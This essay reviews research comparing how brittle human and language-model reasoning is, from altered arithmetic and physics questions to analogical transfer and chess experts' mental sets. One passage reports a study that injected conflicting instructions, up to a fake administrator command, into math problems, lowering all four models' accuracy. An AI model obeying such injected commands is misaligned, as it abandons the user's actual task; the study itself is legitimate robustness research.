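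At least one of the intended answers is wrong. In one question, a painting is to Ali's left, someone moves it left, and the intended answer is that it is now to Ali's right. Thirty percent of participants chose that answer. In the mirror-image question, a painting on Ali's right is moved right, and the intended answer is correctly that it is still on Ali's right. In another question, Ali throws a bowling ball that was close by, and the intended answer is that the ball is still close. Only about one participant in ten agreed.

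A subtler problem is that the soup question doesn't give the soup's starting temperature. Hot soup on a table gets colder, but soup from the refrigerator gets warmer whatever happens to the stove. Coffee is usually hot when someone puts it on a table, so "colder" is a safer answer for coffee than for stew. Replacing one with the other therefore changes more than the wording.

Temperature alone probably can't explain why almost nobody chose "colder" for the stew, since stew on a table is often hot. A cooperative reader may also wonder why the question mentions a stove and conclude that Ali is about to heat the stew. People are less likely to heat a cup of coffee on a stove. On this reading, the answers depend on the object because people know what stoves are for.

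Other research supports the idea that people fill in what a question leaves out. In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder compared more than 20 models with a matched group of people on 11 tasks about two causes of a single effect. Most models reasoned in a more rule-like way than people, who seemed to allow for causes the question didn't mention. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well or better* (2026), a study of reading comprehension, found that both people and weaker models had particular trouble with questions that invited a reasonable but unstated inference.

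But disputed answers can't explain all the human errors. DeepSeek-R1 gave the intended answer to 90 percent of the questions, so a careful literal reader can evidently reach most of them. And some questions leave little room for interpretation. In one scene, a window is behind Ali, who throws a baseball forward. Presumably all the participants know the ball is moving away from the window, but only 45 percent said the window doesn't break. If people who understand a scene fail it 55 percent of the time, a failure can raise the odds that a test-taker doesn't understand it by a factor of at most about 1.8.

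The questions about compass directions also have clear answers, but wrong answers to them are harder to interpret. If a box is east of Ali and Ali turns around, the box is still east of Ali, but only 36 percent of participants said so. Studdiford and Lupyan note that adults often misunderstand compass directions, so many of the participants who got this wrong may not have understood them. In that case, their errors would not show that people who understand something are brittle.

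Studdiford and Lupyan also emphasize that people reason better about the compass direction of a distant city than of a nearby painting. People averaged 64 percent for the city and 58 percent for the painting, with overlapping margins of error, so this difference is much less impressive than the one between coffee and stew.

### What the insides of a model can say about people

Similar errors could come from different causes, so Studdiford and Lupyan looked inside the models. They concentrated on attention heads, which are components that carry information from one word to another. To find out what a head responds to, they ran a question through the model and replaced that head's activity with its activity on an altered question. They used two kinds of alteration:

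- **Content:** "The painting is north of Ali" becomes "The mountain is north of Ali", which leaves the answer the same.
- **Structure:** "The painting is north of Ali" becomes "The painting is south of Ali", which changes the answer.

A head is content-sensitive if the first kind of replacement affects the model's answer more, and abstraction-sensitive if the second kind does. Gemma had heads of both types. The researchers then switched off more and more heads of each type and measured how well the model's answers still matched people's. Switching off content-sensitive heads reduced the match most, both in Gemma and on average across 15 models. In Gemma, switching off abstraction-sensitive heads reduced the match less than switching off heads at random.

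Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that these models give human-like answers because they match patterns, and that people's everyday reasoning also relies heavily on pattern matching. The conclusion about models is plausible, but the randomly chosen heads in the experiment were not matched for depth. Content-sensitive heads tend to be in earlier layers, where damage can disrupt everything that comes later, and switching them off also lowered accuracy. Some of the lost resemblance to human answers may therefore come from general damage.

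The inference from models to people is even weaker. People's answers vary with the object in the scene, so any part of a model that tracks objects could help predict those answers, however people arrive at them. The models also learned from text that people wrote, so they could have picked up human patterns of error without the process that produces them in people. Similarly, scores alone could not distinguish the two students who failed the librarian problem for different reasons.

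Studdiford and Lupyan point out that someone who gets the painting question wrong can reconsider and see the mistake, and they don't claim that people lack abstract models of the world. A model can likewise contain heads that respond to "north" and "south" and still give an answer that depends on the painting. Brittle answers therefore don't rule out some grasp of the abstract relation, which is a problem for the brittleness argument.

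### Changing the instructions

Researchers can also keep a problem the same and change only the instructions. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, had people and five open models rate how offensive a text was or name the emotion in it. Each task had a basic instruction and nine altered ones. Ten people judged each text under each instruction, and nobody saw more than one instruction for the same task. Each model judged each text 100 times per instruction.

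These judgments are partly subjective, so the researchers measured how far the spread of answers moved, not how many answers became wrong. Their measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when two sets of answers have the same distribution and increases as they differ. Some of the results, with the models' scores averaged, were:

| Task and change to the instruction | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
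| Offensiveness: changing a conjunction | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Offensiveness: reversing the order of the labels | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Offensiveness: misspelling labels | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Offensiveness: offering a finer or coarser set of labels | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Emotion: changing a conjunction | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Emotion: shuffling the labels | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Emotion: misspelling labels | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Emotion: replacing the labels with equivalents | 0.44 | 0.42 |

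Each score is best compared with the score for a trivial change of conjunction. People score above 0.3 even on that change, but this doesn't show that they are more brittle than the models, because two groups of ten people would give somewhat different answers even to identical instructions, and a sample of 100 answers varies much less. Compared with the trivial change, reversing the labels raised the models' score from 0.06 to 0.27 but hardly raised the human score. Replacing the emotion labels raised both.

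Some of the smaller changes did affect people's answers. Reversing the labels shifted their offensiveness ratings, and misspelling the emotion labels shifted their choice of emotion, as did telling them to be careful. Shuffling the emotion labels and misspelling the offensiveness labels had no detectable effect. The statistical test treated all the answers as independent, but each person judged 20 texts, so a few unusual raters could have produced the weaker effects.

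The label results are also not a clear case of brittleness. Someone choosing from four grades of offensiveness instead of six has to answer differently, and a near-synonym for an emotion may fit a text slightly better or worse. Reordering the labels, however, should make no difference. The models did worse than people on this kind of change, though the largest had only 70 billion weights and none was among the leading models of 2025.

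A model's instability can also reflect the texts it is labeling. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared texts on which three human coders agreed with texts on which they disagreed. Rewording the instructions generally changed the models' labels more often on the texts that divided the coders, although the pattern varied by model.

*Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023) shows how easily researchers can misjudge what people would do. In 2022, Albert Webson and Ellie Pavlick found that models did about as well with irrelevant or misleading instructions as with proper ones. They assumed that people would do much worse, and took the result as a reason to doubt that models understood instructions as people do. The 2023 study tested that assumption by giving people such instructions.

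The task was to say whether one sentence follows from another, but some participants saw an irrelevant remark instead of the instruction. When the remark was that inflections are annoying and that Middle English thankfully got rid of most of them, people still answered 79 percent of the questions correctly, and the four models scored between 67 and 83 percent. People also did well with irrelevant remarks in general, and their scores varied less than the models' did. Like the models, people had guessed what the task was.

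People and models responded differently to misleading instructions. For example, the researchers asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, using pairs for which the answer was the opposite of the answer to the original question. People answered the question they were given. T0++, a model specially trained to follow instructions, always answered the original question instead, and GPT-4 did the same with this wording. Across all the misleading instructions, GPT-4 behaved more like people than the other models did, but its results varied a lot.

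Those models failed because they did *not* change their answers. A test that only rewarded stable answers would have counted this as robustness. The results for the models are now out of date, but the finding about people still stands. People don't show the behavior that the earlier study used as its standard for judging machines.

### Believable conclusions

Logic problems can be altered in ways whose effect on the correct answer nobody disputes. The argument "all birds have beaks, robins have beaks, so robins are birds" sounds fine until you replace robins with octopuses, which also have beaks. The two arguments have the same form, and the conclusion doesn't follow in either.

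Jonathan Evans and colleagues showed in 1983 that people judge arguments partly by how believable their conclusions are. Their participants accepted 71 percent of invalid arguments with believable conclusions and 10 percent of those with unbelievable ones. For valid arguments, the rates were 89 and 56 percent.

In a 2024 study, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues gave people and several language models logical problems with believable and unbelievable content. Both groups reasoned better when the logical answer was believable, and both tended to accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions. Content also affected performance on the selection task.

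This is better evidence of shared brittleness than the soup question, because an argument's validity doesn't depend on temperature. Some participants and some models may still have judged whether the conclusion was true instead of whether the argument was valid. The models in the study are several generations old, so the result doesn't show that current models have the same bias.

The way researchers present the material can also affect whether people or models score higher. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025), an earlier version of the reading study, repeated an experiment in which people had understood short statements better than models. People again did well when they could look back at the statement while answering. When the researchers made rereading harder, human accuracy fell below that of GPT-4 and Falcon-180B, an open model. A language model always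 has the whole text available, so it is unclear which condition makes the comparison fairer.

### Tests without people

Much of the best-known evidence of machine brittleness comes from studies that did not test people. In GSM-Symbolic, the 2024 study that introduced the kiwi question, researchers at Apple took 100 school arithmetic problems from a popular test and made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. The 25 models they tested generally did worse on the new versions than on the originals. The researchers suggested that the models lacked genuine logical reasoning.

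Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated this part of the study with 20 of the models. Each model's original score came from only 100 questions. A model that gets 80 percent of such questions right in the long run will often score 76 or 84 percent on a particular hundred, so a drop of a few points may be due to chance. Długosz and colleagues found a significant change in only 8 of the 20 models, using a statistical method that allowed for differences in difficulty between questions.

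Długosz and colleagues also found that the new versions contained larger numbers on average, although the original study had said that the range did not increase significantly. After they allowed for this, the change in performance was no longer significant for four of the eight models. Different models had different weaknesses. Phi-2, a small model, no longer did significantly worse on the new versions when it could write code to do the arithmetic. The same was true of Gemma 2B, another small model, when the examples in its prompt listed the known quantities before solving the problem. There were only two models for which the researchers found no explanation except patterns learned from the training data.

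This doesn't show that the other 12 models were robust. The test used only 100 original questions, so a small but real drop could easily fail to reach statistical significance. The models were also old and had fewer than 30 billion weights each. Długosz and colleagues didn't retest the versions with irrelevant remarks, so their criticism doesn't apply to the kiwi result.

In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) tested newer models on altered versions of the same 100 problems. Her 4,473 questions included paraphrases, typing errors, layout changes, and irrelevant or excessive context, each at up to five levels of severity. The stronger models, such as o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, handled rewording and layout changes well. GPT-4o mini had trouble with added context that Gemini 2.5 Flash managed easily.

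All four models did badly on two other kinds of change. The first added an instruction that conflicted with the problem, from a mild suggestion to a supposed command from an administrator. Each model's accuracy fell below 80 percent of its normal score at some level of severity. The second made the problem impossible, and the models often calculated an answer anyway. They were much better at refusing to answer when essential information was missing.

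People might well share these two weaknesses. Webson's participants followed misleading instructions faithfully, so some people would probably obey an authoritative order to do the wrong calculation. In the Moses experiments, about half the answers to distorted questions accepted the false name. Nobody gave Golsefid's questions to people, and the models she tested are no longer among the strongest, so her results don't establish how people or the best current models would do.

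Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, infer more from models alone. Their 14,320 questions ask, for example, whether someone who will *probably* be at a party *might* be there. They write that a "genuine reasoner will produce the same answer" across all their rewordings, which is a form of the robustness premise. To catch models that favor "yes" or "no", they scored each model separately on questions where "yes" was correct and questions where "no" was correct, then took the lower score. By this measure, only 9 of 29 models beat chance.

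Hasan and colleagues found that rewording the same negation changed the models' accuracy by up to 64 percentage points. That is a serious fault in a model someone wants to rely on. But they chose not to compare the models with people, and negation is awkward for people too. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that a question beginning "Is it not correct that" usually invites a listener to agree. Until someone measures how consistently people answer these questions, the results can't show that a genuine reasoner would do better.

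Some tests involve people only to check the questions. For *Brittlebench* (2026), three experts compared original and altered questions to see whether the original answer still held. This guards against changes that make a question unanswerable, but it doesn't measure how many people would get the altered question right.

Without a human group, researchers can still show that a model is unreliable, compare it with other models, or identify a shortcut it uses, as they did with BERT. But they can't calculate the likelihood ratio, because they don't know its denominator, which is how often people who understand the subject fail after the same change. They are also less likely to notice when a change makes the problems harder for everyone. If Apple's researchers had given both sets of arithmetic problems to people without calculators, lower human scores on the altered set might have alerted them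 to its larger numbers.

### Which changes affect whom

| Change | People | Models | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different object in an everyday scene | Affected, sometimes strongly | Affected | Studdiford and Lupyan; some intended answers are doubtful |
| Asking for the outcome instead of the cause | Affected in some scenes | Affected in some scenes | Studdiford and Lupyan |
| Believable instead of unbelievable conclusion | Affected | Affected | Evans and colleagues for people, Lampinen and colleagues for both; older models |
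| Different set of answer labels | Affected | Affected | Li, Papay and Klinger; some shift is reasonable |
| Misspelled labels | Slightly affected in one of two tasks | Affected more | Li, Papay and Klinger |
| Different order of labels | Slightly affected in one of two tasks | Affected more | Li, Papay and Klinger |
| Irrelevant remark instead of an instruction | Mostly unaffected | Mostly unaffected | Webson and colleagues; models from 2023 and before |
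| Misleading instruction | Follow it | Often ignore it, GPT-4 less so | Webson and colleagues |
| New names and numbers in arithmetic | Not tested | 8 of 20 older models significantly affected | Długosz and colleagues |
| Paraphrase or new layout in arithmetic | Not tested | Stronger models mostly unaffected | Golsefid |
| Conflicting instruction in arithmetic | Not tested | All four models affected | Golsefid |
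| Impossible or false premise | Often miss it, but on different questions | All four models often miss it | Moses experiments for people, Golsefid for models |

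## How often people carry learning over to new problems

Transfer is what psychologists call applying something learned in one setting to another. It is a harder test of generalization than answering an altered version of a familiar question. Psychologists have studied transfer for more than a century, and people often fail at it, sometimes minutes after learning exactly what they need.

### Near and far transfer

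Transfer is near if the setting where something is learned is like the setting where it is applied, and far if it is not. In *Cognitive Training*, Gobet and Sala (2022) give studying algebra to get better at geometry as an example of near transfer, and studying algebra to get better at Chinese as an example of far transfer.

Many cases are harder to place, because two settings can be alike in one way and different in another. Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci therefore proposed nine dimensions in *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002). Three concern what people carry over: whether it is a fixed procedure or a general principle, whether success means more speed, more accuracy or a better approach, and how much people have to remember unaided. The other six concern the setting:

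| Dimension | Small change | Large change | Altered arithmetic problem for a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | one kind of algebra problem to another | algebra to medicine | None |
| Place | same room | classroom to market | Doesn't clearly apply |
| Time | same afternoon | years later | Doesn't clearly apply |
| Purpose | one exam to another | exam to household repair | None |
| Company | alone both times | alone, then in a team | None |
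| Form | one written test to another | lecture to woodwork | None |

The kiwi question is near transfer on every dimension that applies, so a critic can fairly object if someone excuses a model's failure on it by pointing out that people fail at far transfer. Lewis and Mitchell's shuffled alphabets are a little further from ordinary text, and the car wash question changes the purpose from describing car washes to planning a trip. These placements are rough, because the distance that matters is from the test to the closest material in the model's training data, which outsiders rarely know.

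### Practice with rectangles

In 1900 many educators believed that Latin and other demanding subjects strengthened the mind in general, much as exercise strengthens a muscle. Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth tested the idea in 1901. According to Bransford and Schwartz's *Rethinking Transfer*, people estimated the areas of rectangles, practiced with feedback, and then estimated the areas of circles and triangles. Little of what they had learned carried over, and Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that there was no general skill of estimating area.

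Thorndike later argued that practice in one task helps with another to the extent that the tasks share elements. For example, addition helps with multiplication because multiplication is largely addition. Thorndike's claim about people closely resembles Marcus's view that neural networks do best near their training examples.

### The fortress and the tumor

The best-known experiments on transfer use a medical problem that the psychologist Karl Duncker devised. A patient has a stomach tumor, and doctors can't operate. Strong rays would destroy the tumor but also the healthy tissue in their path, while weak rays would harm neither. The task is to find a way to destroy the tumor without destroying the healthy tissue.

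One good answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumor from different directions, so they are strong only where they meet. Only 2 of Duncker's 42 participants found it, and both had help. Duncker also noticed that people found it more often when the problem mentioned "particles" instead of "rays", perhaps because it is easier to imagine dividing particles.

Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave students a story with the same structure. A general wants to capture a fortress, but mines on every road will explode if a large force passes. He splits his army into small groups, which approach along different roads and arrive together. The experiments differed in whether students had to remember the story and whether anyone told them it might help:

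| What the students had | Gave the converging-rays answer |
|---|---|
| No story (50 students) | 8% |
| The story to look at, and a hint to use it (47) | 76% |
| Three memorized stories, one of them relevant, and a hint (12) | 92% |
| The same three memorized stories, no hint (15) | 20% |
| One memorized story, before any hint (37) | 43% |
| The same 37 students, after a hint | 76% |

Students who got the hint learned only that an earlier story might help, not how. Of the 15 students who had memorized three stories and got no hint, 12 said they hadn't thought to use any of them. They remembered the fortress story as well as the students who got the hint, recalling about 33 of its 43 statements on average. Bauernschmidt later repeated the comparison in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and again found that the hint made a significant difference.

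A person can have the knowledge a problem requires and still fail because nothing brings it to mind. A wrong answer alone doesn't show whether the person lacked the knowledge or didn't use it. A hint to use earlier learning distinguishes the two cases, because it can help only people who have the knowledge.

Gick and Holyoak also checked that the hint did not give the answer away, which is the safeguard needed in the calculator example. Ten students memorized an irrelevant story instead. One had found the answer before reading the story, and none of the other nine found the answer afterwards, even when told to use the story.

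These results show how weak the evidence from one failure can be. In the experiment with a single memorized story, 26 students found the answer only after reading the story, and 12 of them needed the hint. So 46 percent of the people who could use the story failed at first, and such a failure can raise the odds that someone can't use it by a factor of at most about 2.2. With three memorized stories, the factor is at most about 1.3, assuming that the students who got no hint would have done as well with one as those who got it. The groups were small, so both figures are rough.

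Students who remember the general's plan and turn it into a treatment after a vague reminder clearly grasp how the plan works. Their understanding is arguably incomplete, because seeing where an idea applies is part of understanding it, and with the hint they had to do much less of this themselves. Students who know that one of three stories is relevant can try each in turn, but nobody can search a lifetime of memories that way.

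Some students failed even with the hint. Novick and Holyoak (1991) distinguish retrieving an earlier problem from mapping it onto the new one, which here means working out that the army corresponds to the rays and the fortress to the tumor. A solver may also have to adapt the old solution, because a doctor can't direct rays by giving orders, as a general directs soldiers. The biology-teaching review *Transfer* likewise separates students who don't recognize that earlier material is relevant from those who recognize it but struggle to apply it.

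Recalling an earlier problem can also lead people to a wrong solution. In another of Gick and Holyoak's experiments, ten students read a version of the story in which the general dug a tunnel under the mines. Eight of them suggested cutting or tunneling through to the tumor, compared with 43 percent of the other students, even though the problem ruled out an operation. Models make a similar mistake when they give the standard solution to an altered puzzle.

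### One puzzle in several disguises

Besides failing to recall a relevant earlier problem, people can be slowed by how a new one is presented. In 1985 Kenneth Kotovsky, John Hayes and Herbert Simon compared versions of the three-disc Tower of Hanoi. In some, monsters pass globes of different sizes to one another, while in others each monster keeps its globe but can shrink or enlarge it. The versions have the same structure, with each legal move in one matching a legal move in another, yet some took people about 16 times as long to solve as others.

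Kotovsky and his colleagues traced much of the difference to memory. Some sets of rules are so awkward to apply that people have little capacity left for planning ahead. The disguise is therefore an auxiliary factor, and practice with the rules should reduce its effect. The 16-fold figure measures difficulty and doesn't show how much solving one version helps with the next.

The evidence is mixed on how often people carry learning over to new problems. Gick and Holyoak report that Hayes and Simon found some transfer between versions of the Tower of Hanoi in 1977. But in a 1974 study by Reed and colleagues, solving one river-crossing puzzle helped people with another only when the experimenters explained how the two corresponded.

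### The market and the classroom

People can fail to carry over even skills they use every day, which are more familiar to them than laboratory puzzles. In 1985 Terezinha Nunes Carraher and her colleagues studied five children who sold goods on the streets of Recife, in Brazil. The researchers posed as customers, then gave the children similar calculations in a formal test. According to Nunes Carraher (2024), a translation of the study, the children solved 98.2 percent of 63 problems at the stall. In the formal test they solved about 74 percent of word problems and 37 percent of sums given without context. The researchers counted spoken answers in both settings, so poor handwriting can't explain the gap.

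One twelve-year-old sold coconuts for 35 cruzeiros each. Asked the price of four, he started from the price of three, 105, and worked up to 140. On a later test, he used the school method to multiply 35 by 4 and got 200, because he added the carried 2 to the 3 before multiplying. He had a sound method at the stall, but the test's format led him to use one he had not mastered.

Five children is a small sample, but a recent study in India confirms the pattern on a much larger scale. In *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues surveyed 1,436 children who worked in markets. Undercover buyers asked for odd quantities, such as 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15, and paid with a 200-rupee note. The child had to calculate the total, 37 rupees, and the change. In Kolkata,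 at least 95 percent of the children got each purchase right by their second try, mostly in their heads.

Only 32 percent of the same children could divide a three-digit number by a single digit on a standard school test, but the purchases required no long division. Subtraction is a fairer comparison, because the children subtracted every time they gave change. Only 54 percent passed the written subtraction test, and 43 percent could solve spoken subtraction problems after two attempts. Tests in Delhi showed the same gap, and paying children for correct answers made no detectable difference.

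In Delhi the researchers also gave the children problems that were progressively less like their usual work. The children answered correctly 96 percent of the time about their own goods at their own price, and 88 percent of the time when only the price changed. Their accuracy fell to 69 percent with a second item, and to 61 percent with two items and unfamiliar units, but these later steps also added more arithmetic or more to remember. Changing only the price comes close to a human version of Apple's arithmetic test. The children undoubtedly understood the task but did somewhat worse when the price changed, perhaps because they knew some of their usual totals by heart.

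School knowledge didn't carry over well to the market either. Children in Delhi who attended school but did not work in markets did better at written division than working children (56 percent compared with 15 percent). They also solved nearly all the hypothetical market problems when they had pen, paper and unlimited time, but only about 60 percent could work out what a customer owed in a pretend market. In another comparison, 1 percent of schoolchildren solved a market problem that more than a third of working children solved. The two groups differed in more than their experience of selling, but a difference in general ability can't explain why each did better on the kind of problem it was used to.

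### Brain training

Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet have several times pooled the research on whether chess, music and memory training improve the mind in general, as people once claimed Latin did. Their 2017 paper *Does Far Transfer Exist?* reports that the apparent benefits of such training were smaller in better-designed studies.

Gobet and Sala's later review covers 14 meta-analyses, with 332 samples and 21,968 people. It found near transfer, in that people who practiced one memory task, for example, also improved on similar tasks. The average far-transfer effect was 0.12 standard deviations, enough to put the average trained person ahead of about 55 percent of untrained people. When Gobet and Sala used only studies in which the comparison group did some other activity, and corrected for the tendency to publish positive results, the far-transfer effect was 0.00.

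In 2019 a group of 48 researchers disputed this conclusion, arguing that each kind of training should have its own pattern of effects. Barnett and Ceci had also called a single figure for far transfer misguided. Gobet and Sala answer that one can test whether the effects differ, and that the differences between kinds of training were no larger than chance would produce. Their answer is persuasive for the training they studied, though only three chess samples met the stricter standard. It doesn't extend to analogies between stories or to years of schooling.

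The robustness premise is about performance within one subject, so chess players who don't get better at mathematics are not a counterexample to it. The fortress and market studies are much better evidence against it. The training results are instead relevant to complaints, like Marcus's about OpenAI's mathematical system, that a model's skill may not carry over to other subjects. Chess lessons don't seem to help children much outside chess either, although children have many other abilities to draw on.

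### Is transfer rare, or do tests miss it?

In 1993 the psychologist Douglas Detterman reviewed the field in a chapter titled "The Case for the Prosecution". He defined transfer as repeating a behavior in a new situation, and concluded that it is rare and that its likelihood depends directly on how similar the two situations are, much as Thorndike had thought. Most studies failed to find transfer, he wrote, and the rest found it only by using generous criteria. By his definition, a study that told people an earlier story might help would be using generous criteria.

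Bransford and Schwartz replied in 1999 that the usual tests are too narrow. They compare test-takers with a sequestered jury, because test-takers can't look things up, ask a colleague or try again after feedback. Employers expect new staff to learn quickly, not to know everything on the first day. On this view, a test should measure how well earlier learning prepares people for new learning.

In one study, fifth graders and college students wrote plans to save bald eagles from extinction. Neither group's plans were remotely adequate. For example, none of the college students considered that chicks might become attached to the people feeding them. But when the researchers asked what they would want to know first, the fifth graders mostly asked about individual eagles, such as what they eat, while the college students asked about habitats, predators and which specialists to consult. The plans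 alone would not have shown this difference. The researchers could only presume that it came from earlier biology lessons.

Another study gives stronger evidence because it controlled what the students learned. Some students looked for patterns in data from memory experiments, while others summarized a textbook chapter on the same experiments. Both groups then heard a lecture and predicted the results of a new experiment. The students who had studied the data did much better. But a third group, who studied the data twice and heard no lecture, did very poorly. Studying the data had prepared students to learn from the lecture, but it wasn't enough for them to make good predictions without one.

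This reply defends the value of education more than the premise that people generalize robustly. Bransford and Schwartz agree that people often fail when they face a new problem unaided, which is how critics usually test language models. *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* shows that researchers still disagree widely about transfer. Some call it rare and others call it ubiquitous, while David Carraher and Analúcia Schliemann, who worked on the Recife study, doubt that the concept is worth improving.

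### A preference for simple rules

People's failures to generalize are partly systematic. In *How Can We Characterize Human Generalization*, Thalmann and Schulz (2025) argue that people look for simple rules, even where a simple rule is wrong. For instance, people learn straight-line relationships faster than curved ones and tend to treat a curve as a straight line.

In a 2014 experiment, Ben Vermaercke and colleagues trained people and rats to sort pictures into two categories. In one version, a single feature decided the category, so a simple rule worked. In the other, the category depended on two features together. People and rats learned both versions equally well. On new pictures, the rats did about as well as before in both versions, but people's performance dropped substantially in the version with no simple rule.

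The rats probably did better on the second version because they compared each new picture with ones they had seen, while the people kept looking for a rule. Looking for a rule serves people well when a simple one exists. The brittleness argument would imply that the rats understood the second version better, but the more robust performer on a test does not necessarily have the deeper understanding.

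Thalmann and Schulz suggest that learning carries over when two tasks can use the same mental representation. For example, a flute player learning the piano can reuse what they know about musical notes. Thalmann and Schulz are more pessimistic about training than Gobet and Sala, and cite a 2018 study in which large gains on one memory task did not extend even to very similar tasks.

### Giving a model the same test

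A comparable test of a language model would use a new problem and a story with the same structure. The model would get four prompts, each in a separate conversation:

| Prompt | What it measures |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | How often the model finds the answer anyway |
| The relevant story among irrelevant ones, then the problem | Whether it uses the story unprompted |
| The same, with a remark that an earlier story may help | Whether it can use the story once told to look |
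| Only irrelevant stories, with the same remark | Whether the remark gives the answer away |

A model that succeeds with the third prompt but not the second has what it needs but fails to use it, like most of Gick and Holyoak's students. If it also fails with the third, it failed to understand the story, map it onto the new problem or adapt it. The tumor problem itself would be unsuitable for this test because it appears in many textbooks. Thalmann and Schulz recommend tasks that are new to both people and machines, drawn from several subjects so that experience with one doesn't decide the result.

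The one remaining mismatch would be that the model has the stories in its prompt, whereas the students had to remember them. To test retrieval from long-term memory, researchers could train the model further on a newly written story and pose the problem later without the story in the prompt. They could also follow Bransford and Schwartz by letting the model read a short lesson or get feedback on its attempts, then comparing its progress with that of a model without the earlier training.

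The car wash experiments come close to this design, but their hints give away too much: Jo's follow-up question points directly to the missing fact. To make the hint as vague as Gick and Holyoak's, researchers could tell the model only that some everyday fact the user hasn't mentioned may matter. They could then add the same hint to the gift-card version of the question. If the model recommended driving in that version too, it would only have learned from the hint to distrust the obvious answer.

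## Experts on unfamiliar problems

Gick and Holyoak's students had known the fortress story for only a few minutes, so a defender of the robustness premise could reply that they understood it only shallowly. Experts provide a stricter test, because hardly anyone doubts that a chess master understands chess or that a radiologist understands scans. Psychologists have studied how experts perform when a problem departs from their routine.

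### What chess masters remember

In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) tested a master, a strong club player and a beginner. Each looked at a chess position for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory. When the position came from the middle of a real game, with about 25 pieces on the board, the master placed about 16 correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had with real positions.

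Chase and Simon's explanation was that masters have the same short-term memory as everyone else, with room for about five items. But a master recognizes familiar groups of four or five pieces, called chunks, and stores each group as one item. These stored patterns probably guide play as well. Adriaan de Groot had already found that masters consider about as many moves as weaker players, or fewer, but think of better ones.

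Three people are a small sample, and later work corrected the claim that the master's advantage disappears on random positions. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) collected 13 experiments. In 12 of them, the strongest players remembered more of the random positions than the weakest. Players recalled about one more piece for every 400 rating points, compared with five more on real positions. *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) found a similar advantage in music and computer programming. Across all fields, the correlation between expertise and memory for random material was 0.41, or 0.29 after adjusting for unpublished negative results. This is probably because a few familiar groups turn up by chance even on a random board, and experts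 know more of them.

Random chess boards are weak evidence of brittleness because shuffling the pieces destroys the relations between them that a player understands. Lewis and Mitchell's made-up alphabets, by contrast, each had a definite order that a solver could use. The chess experiment still shows that an expert's performance can depend heavily on having seen similar material before.

### A familiar checkmate

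Stored patterns can also hinder problem solving. In 1942 Abraham Luchins gave people five problems about measuring out water with jugs, all solvable by the same method. Over 80 percent kept using that method on two more problems that had a shorter solution. When the method didn't work on another problem, 64 percent failed to solve it, compared with 5 percent of people without the earlier practice. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set.

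Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, looked for the effect in chess. They made a position in which White could force checkmate in five moves with the "smothered mate", a sequence every serious player learns, or in three moves with a less familiar one. They asked 34 strong players to find the shortest win, with no time limit. Players who missed the three-move win then saw the same position with one piece moved, so that the smothered mate no longer worked.

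| Players | Found the shorter mate | Found it after missing it, once the familiar mate was blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 6 of 6 | – |
| International Masters | 3 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| Masters | 2 of 11 | 9 of 9 |
| Candidate Masters | 0 of 11 | 11 of 11 |

All the players noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for a shorter mate. Those who didn't find one typically looked for eight or nine seconds, about as long as those who did, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the difference.

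The researchers also gave the blocked position to weaker players. A familiar solution had reduced the experts' performance to roughly that of players rated 600 points lower, who would normally have almost no chance of beating them.

Below grandmaster level, 23 of the 28 players missed the shorter mate, though all 23 turned out to be able to find it. If we treat the 28 as a sample of people who understand, missing the shorter mate raises the odds that a player doesn't understand by a factor of at most about 1.2.

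Even other experts didn't expect this. Bilalić and colleagues showed both solutions to 12 strong players and asked how many people would find the shorter one. The players predicted that 74 percent of Masters and 59 percent of Candidate Masters would find it, but the true figures were 18 percent and zero. One said "no Master would miss" it. If strong players overestimate other strong players this badly, an outsider's guess at how an expert would do is not very reliable.

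The results also suggest that the best players are less easily trapped. Six grandmasters are too few to show that grandmasters are immune, and the curve Bilalić and colleagues fitted to all the results gives a typical grandmaster only a 64 percent chance of finding the shorter mate. But a second experiment, with 36 other experts and four more ordinary positions, showed the same trend. International Masters and grandmasters found the best move 92 percent of the time, Masters 69 percent and Candidate Masters 35 percent.

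Stronger players were more likely to see the best move immediately and so avoid the trap. They were also better at escaping it. In the three positions where some players saw the best move immediately, the top group later found it in 11 of the 12 cases where they had missed it at first, compared with 11 of 32 for Candidate Masters.

A third experiment used 12 specialists in one line of play. They saw a position in which a standard plan works, then one in which a small detail rules it out. In the final position the detail was still there, but other changes had made the plan good again. Four of the five grandmasters found the plan, and none of the seven other players did. The failures look like a mental set in reverse, with players rejecting a good plan because they had just been right to reject it. But nobody saw the final position without seeing the other two first, so the players may have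 missed the plan because the position was hard.

### Looking without seeing

In *Why good thoughts block better ones*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) recorded players' eye movements to find out how a familiar solution blocks a better one. Players who had found one solution said they were looking for a better one, but they kept looking at the parts of the board relevant to the first. A stored pattern therefore suggests an answer and then steers attention toward whatever fits that answer, without the player noticing.

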